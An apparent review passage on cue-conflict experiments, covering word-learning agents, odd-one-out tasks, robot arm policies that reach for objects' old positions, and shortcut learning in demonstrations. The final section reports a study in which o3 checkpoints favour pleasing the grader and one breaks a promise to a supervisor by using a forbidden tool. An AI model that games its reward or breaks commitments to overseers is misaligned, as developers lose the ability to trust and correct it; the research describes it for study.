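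Finding rare agents takes more seeds. If one agent in 100 behaves unusually, a group of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing no such agents. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 299 agents.

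## Similar tests in three-dimensional worlds, on robots and in language models

A maze agent starts from random weights, can train in under an hour and receives pictures in which researchers control every pixel. Researchers can therefore train hundreds of agents and know which cues were available to them. Richer settings lack some or all of these advantages. An agent moving through a three-dimensional room sees each object from changing distances and angles. A robot policy or a language model usually starts from a network that has already learned from a large collection of images or text. Researchers have run conflict tests in all of these settings, but mostly on a few trained networks.

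### A black pencil called "dax"

Young children tend to assume that a new word for an unfamiliar object refers to its shape, not its colour, size or texture. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) adapts the test that revealed this tendency for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agent starts at one end of a simulated room, with two rotating objects at the other. It receives a first-person view of 84 by 84 pixels and a single word, and has 100 steps to bump into the object that matches the word. It gains 10 points for the right object and loses 10 for the wrong one.

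Most of the words clearly referred to either a shape, in any colour, or a colour, on any shape. The made-up word "dax" always went with a black pencil, and the agent never saw black objects or pencils paired with any other word. It could therefore earn the reward whether it took "dax" to mean the colour or the shape. In the test, the agent was given "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Blue and forks were both new to it, so each object had one familiar property and one unfamiliar one.

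An agent's choice depended on the other words it had learned. Agents that learned eight colour words and no shape words strongly preferred the black fork. Agents that learned eight of each also preferred the object with the old colour. Only agents that learned 20 shape words and no colour words clearly preferred shape. The training on "dax" itself was the same in all three groups, so rewards for other tasks can determine how an agent resolves an ambiguous one. Brown and Young later found that earlier goals similarly continued to influence an agent's choices in mazes.

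Hill and colleagues suggest that agents in the balanced group favoured colour because they receive it directly as pixel values. The shape result is harder to interpret because that group differed from the others in both the number and kind of words.

This experiment keeps the main strengths of the maze tests, since the researchers knew the cues, controlled the conflict between them and trained the agents from scratch by reward. It is weaker on repetition, because they ran 16 copies of each agent with different training settings and reported the best five. This selection hides the variation between agents. It can also favour one cue, since skill and cue preference were linked in some of the rebuilt mazes.

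### Choosing the cue with explanations

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), a later team that included Hill, found a way to change which cue an agent follows without changing its rewards. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, they put an agent in a room with four objects and rewarded it for picking the odd one out. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth was unique in none of them.

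Agents trained on reward alone tended to choose the object with the unique colour. Other agents were also trained to predict short sentences that described the objects and explained why a choice was right or wrong. For each agent, the sentences mentioned only one of the three properties. When tested without sentences, these agents chose the object that was unique in that property more than 85% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among the four objects.

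The researchers changed which cue the agents followed by giving the network a second task that required it to represent the intended property. Unlike in the corner maze, no training level separated the cues. This method only works if someone has already thought of the possible cues and knows which one is intended.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the task in which only one property identified the odd object in each episode. Agents trained without explanations learned to solve it when that property was position or colour but generally failed when it was shape or texture, so position and colour seem to have been the easier cues in this environment.

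The team also built a three-dimensional room, but its objects did not vary in shape, so they ran the conflict test in the two-dimensional version. The test used three seeds per condition, enough to show a large effect of the explanations but too few to find rare agents.

### A reward behind a wall

Some tests from research on animals remove a cue instead of setting two against each other. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-dimensional arena with many such tests. In one task, the program holds the agent still while a rewarding green ball drops behind a blue wall. When the agent can move again, it cannot see the ball's colour or shape, so it has to remember where the ball went.

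The task can show whether an agent uses a remembered place when nothing else is available, but not whether it would prefer that place to a visible object. An agent may also fail because it cannot get round the wall, even if it remembers the place. The arena supports decoy goals, so a researcher could turn the task into a conflict test by leaving a similar green ball in plain view elsewhere.

### Robot arms that reach for the old place

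The largest recent body of evidence on object and place comes from robot arms. A vision-language-action policy takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and produces movements. Most of these policies learn by imitation, meaning that they are trained to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations, without any reward. The tests therefore show which cue a network picks up when several predict the correct movement, but they are not evidence about reward training.

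As in the first mazes, object and place coincide in training, and the standard benchmark, a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO, does not separate the two cues. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test scenes differ from the training scenes only by barely visible shifts in the objects' positions.

When researchers replaced the salad dressing that a simulated robot arm was supposed to pick up with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm closed its gripper where the dressing had been. They also moved target objects by increasing distances. Two of the policies they tested, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time once the target had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. A newer policy, π0.5, reached that point at about 0.4 units.

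Replacing or removing the target is an incomplete conflict test, because a policy that looked for salad dressing would have found none. When the target is moved instead, a policy might recognise it in its new place but still fail because it never learned the movement needed to grasp it there.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that for five of the ten policies they tested, adding unrelated objects to the scene made little difference, but moving the target greatly reduced success. They conclude that the policies had memorised positions instead of learning to recognise the objects. Because they also measured success, they could not fully distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to grasp.

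One of those five, RIPT-VLA, had also trained by reinforcement learning. Its success rate fell by 21 points when the layout changed, compared with 20 points for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA that learned by imitation. One policy is weak evidence, but a similar drop is what one would expect if the reinforcement learning also took place in scenes where the target never moved.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where the gripper first closed, to separate the arm's choice of target from its skill. They swapped the requested object with another object, so the arm had to choose between the requested object and its old place. Five of the six policies they tested almost always went to the old place and closed on the other object. The sixth, π0.5, also usually went to the old place, but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 episodes.

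*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for a policy that puts a named fruit on a plate. After the target fruit and another fruit were swapped, the policy grasped the target in only 3 of 18 episodes.

Success also depends on how far the target has moved. In another set of scenes, π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24% of those that had moved further. Even π0, which almost never reached an object that had swapped places with another, reached 42.5% of targets in the nearest group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cameras guide small corrections near the gripper after the policy has chosen a familiar destination. If so, a test that moves the target only a little will underestimate how much a policy relies on place, much as accidental contacts make preference scores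 less clear in a cramped maze.

### The scene's place and the word's place

If a robot arm still goes to the target's old place after two objects are exchanged, it may be following the look of the scene or the words of the instruction, since training could have associated either with that place. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. That object had been the target in other training scenes, where it stood somewhere else. In this test, an arm that follows the look of the scene would go to the original target's place, one that follows the words would go to where the requested object stood in those other scenes, and one that follows the object itself would go to where it stands now.

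| What guides the arm | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| The scene | The place of the scene's original target |
| The words | The place where the requested object stood when it was the target |
| The object | The requested object's present position |

OpenVLA-OFT and two smaller policies followed the scene, so changing the instruction barely affected where they went. The three policies in the π family mostly followed the instruction to a remembered place. All six had looked alike or nearly alike in the first test, so a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that they all followed position. CoinRun had a similar ambiguity between "go to the wall" and "move right".

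The team then examined the internal processing of π0.5. Networks of this type divide their input into pieces called tokens, and a step called attention determines how much information each token takes from the others. In the original scene, the tokens for "wine bottle" took information from the part of the image where the bottle stood. When the researchers moved the bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. The network had evidently located the bottle, although the arm usually went elsewhere.

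The instruction can affect the arm by two routes. In the first, information from the instruction passes into the image tokens and from there to the tokens that produce the movement. In the second, it passes directly to the movement tokens. The researchers blocked each route in turn and counted how often the arm reached an object that had swapped places. This count was stricter than the earlier one because it excluded cases where the object's new position was also the usual position of another target.

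- With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes.
- With the route through the image blocked, it never did.
- With the direct route blocked, it did so in 64.

The direct route therefore steered the arm towards the old place, while the route through the image helped it find the object. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes when the direct route was blocked, because both routes led to the same place. Mini and colleagues had found a comparable conflict in a maze agent, whose middle layers tracked the position of distant cheese, but whose later layers often did not use that information.

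The researchers strengthened the first route and cancelled the second while the policy ran. In a larger test, this raised the share of moved objects the policy reached from 22.0% to 52.6% without retraining, while success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method did not help with every object, since the same failure can have different causes within a single policy. For a bottle of barbecue sauce, the network showed little sign of having matched the name to the object, so there was no useful signal to strengthen.

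### Changing what the demonstrations have in common

The tests so far used policies that were already trained, on data containing many correlations that nobody has listed. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) controlled the correlation. In simulated training data, they paired one range of camera viewpoints with one set of object positions, and a second range with a second set. They then swapped the two ranges for testing. Policies that relied on the viewpoint reached for the wrong positions.

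To measure how closely viewpoint and position were linked in the training data, the team used normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two quantities are independent and 1 when each determines the other. If the two halves of the data share no viewpoints or positions, it equals

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety, measured as entropy in bits, of the viewpoints and positions within each half. With one viewpoint and one position in each half, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions in each half, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

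The viewpoint still indicates which half of the data a scene comes from, but no longer which of the four positions to reach for. The formula describes the data and cannot be used to predict what a network will learn from them. In the simulations, however, all three kinds of policy relied less on the viewpoint when each half contained more varied viewpoints or the two ranges were closer together.

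More variety can also reduce performance. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own, one policy's success in the crossed test fell to zero because it had learned to identify tasks by their viewpoints.

A repeat of the basic experiment used a real robot arm controlled by π0. One camera had recorded only demonstrations with one object, and a second camera only demonstrations with another. When asked for one object from the other object's viewpoint, the policy succeeded 20% of the time. It often performed the task that the demonstrations had paired with that viewpoint, and people who watched it gave it a shortcut score of 0.6. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both cameras raised success to 75% and reduced the shortcut score to 0.

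The new demonstrations never included the combinations used in the test. They worked because they paired each viewpoint with two different instructions, so the viewpoint alone no longer predicted the movement. They played the same role as distinguishing levels in a maze.

#### When a perfect cue goes unused

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested whether OpenVLA-OFT follows the instruction or the layout of the scene. In one group of LIBERO tasks, ten goals share a single scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. When they swapped in another goal's instruction, OpenVLA-OFT carried it out 97% of the time. In a second group, each task has its own set of objects, so the layout also identifies the task. OpenVLA-OFT followed a swapped instruction in at most 1% of these episodes and nearly always did the scene's usual task. A single policy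 trained on both groups showed the same difference.

π0.5 behaved differently in the second group. It carried out the new instruction in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. Many of those failures could be cases where the arm followed the words to a remembered place and found the wrong object there.

These results suggest that a policy ignores an instruction when something else already identifies the task. To test this, Xie and Alanwar trained OpenVLA further on the tasks that share a scene, after painting a small square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each task. The policy did not learn to use the square. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares.

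Their explanation is that the network could already read instructions, so it had little left to learn from the square. Red had a similar advantage over the cross shape in Brown and Young's mazes when the agent already sought red things. Xie and Alanwar explain the network's reliance on the layout in the other group of tasks the same way, saying that its vision part already represented the layout. Nobody measured beforehand how well the network read instructions or represented the layout, so the explanation fits the results but did not predict them. Xie and Alanwar also did only one training run with squares and one without.

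If a fixed position is the problem, the obvious remedy is to move the objects during training. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a policy trained on scenes in which every object has a random position and angle. Its performance falls far more slowly than π0.5's as the test objects move further from their usual places. The policy also uses a different network and reworded instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of random placement.

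Policies can have high average scores on the newer benchmarks and may still rely on position. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, but its training method alone does not overcome large rearrangements of the scene.

Like the maze experiments, simulated robot tests put cues in conflict under controlled conditions, and some separate more cues than the mazes did. However, most do not repeat the training runs. Zhang and colleagues ran hundreds of episodes for each policy but used only one published version of each, so the differences they found between policies could partly come from the random seeds used in training. Pretraining adds another uncertainty, because what the models had learned before LIBERO training affected the result. The base version of π0.5 could already match object names to moved objects, but the base version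 of π0 could not.

### The grader or the developer

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, apply the logic of a conflict test to language models and mention CoinRun as an early example of the problem. Instead of colour and shape, the competing goals are satisfying the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and doing what users or developers want. If the grader rewards what developers want, a model earns the same score whichever goal it follows. The researchers separate the goals by changing what the model has learned about them. They train one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while the company's leaders want honesty, and a second copy on documents that reverse these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies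 shows whose preferences the model follows. To check the method, the team first trained three models, each to please a known party. The method usually identified the correct party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

The researchers then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. To test choices of coding style, they retrained 36 copies of each version, and the later versions followed the grader more. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were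 40% and 24%. The conflict is as well controlled as in a maze, because the researchers assign each side to each party in turn, but they cannot set a belief as exactly as a pixel, and the extra training may change the model in other ways. All four versions come from a single run because repeating it with hundreds of seeds would cost far too much. In mazes, the remedy is to add training examples that separate the two goals. That may not work here, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will earn full reward on those examples too.
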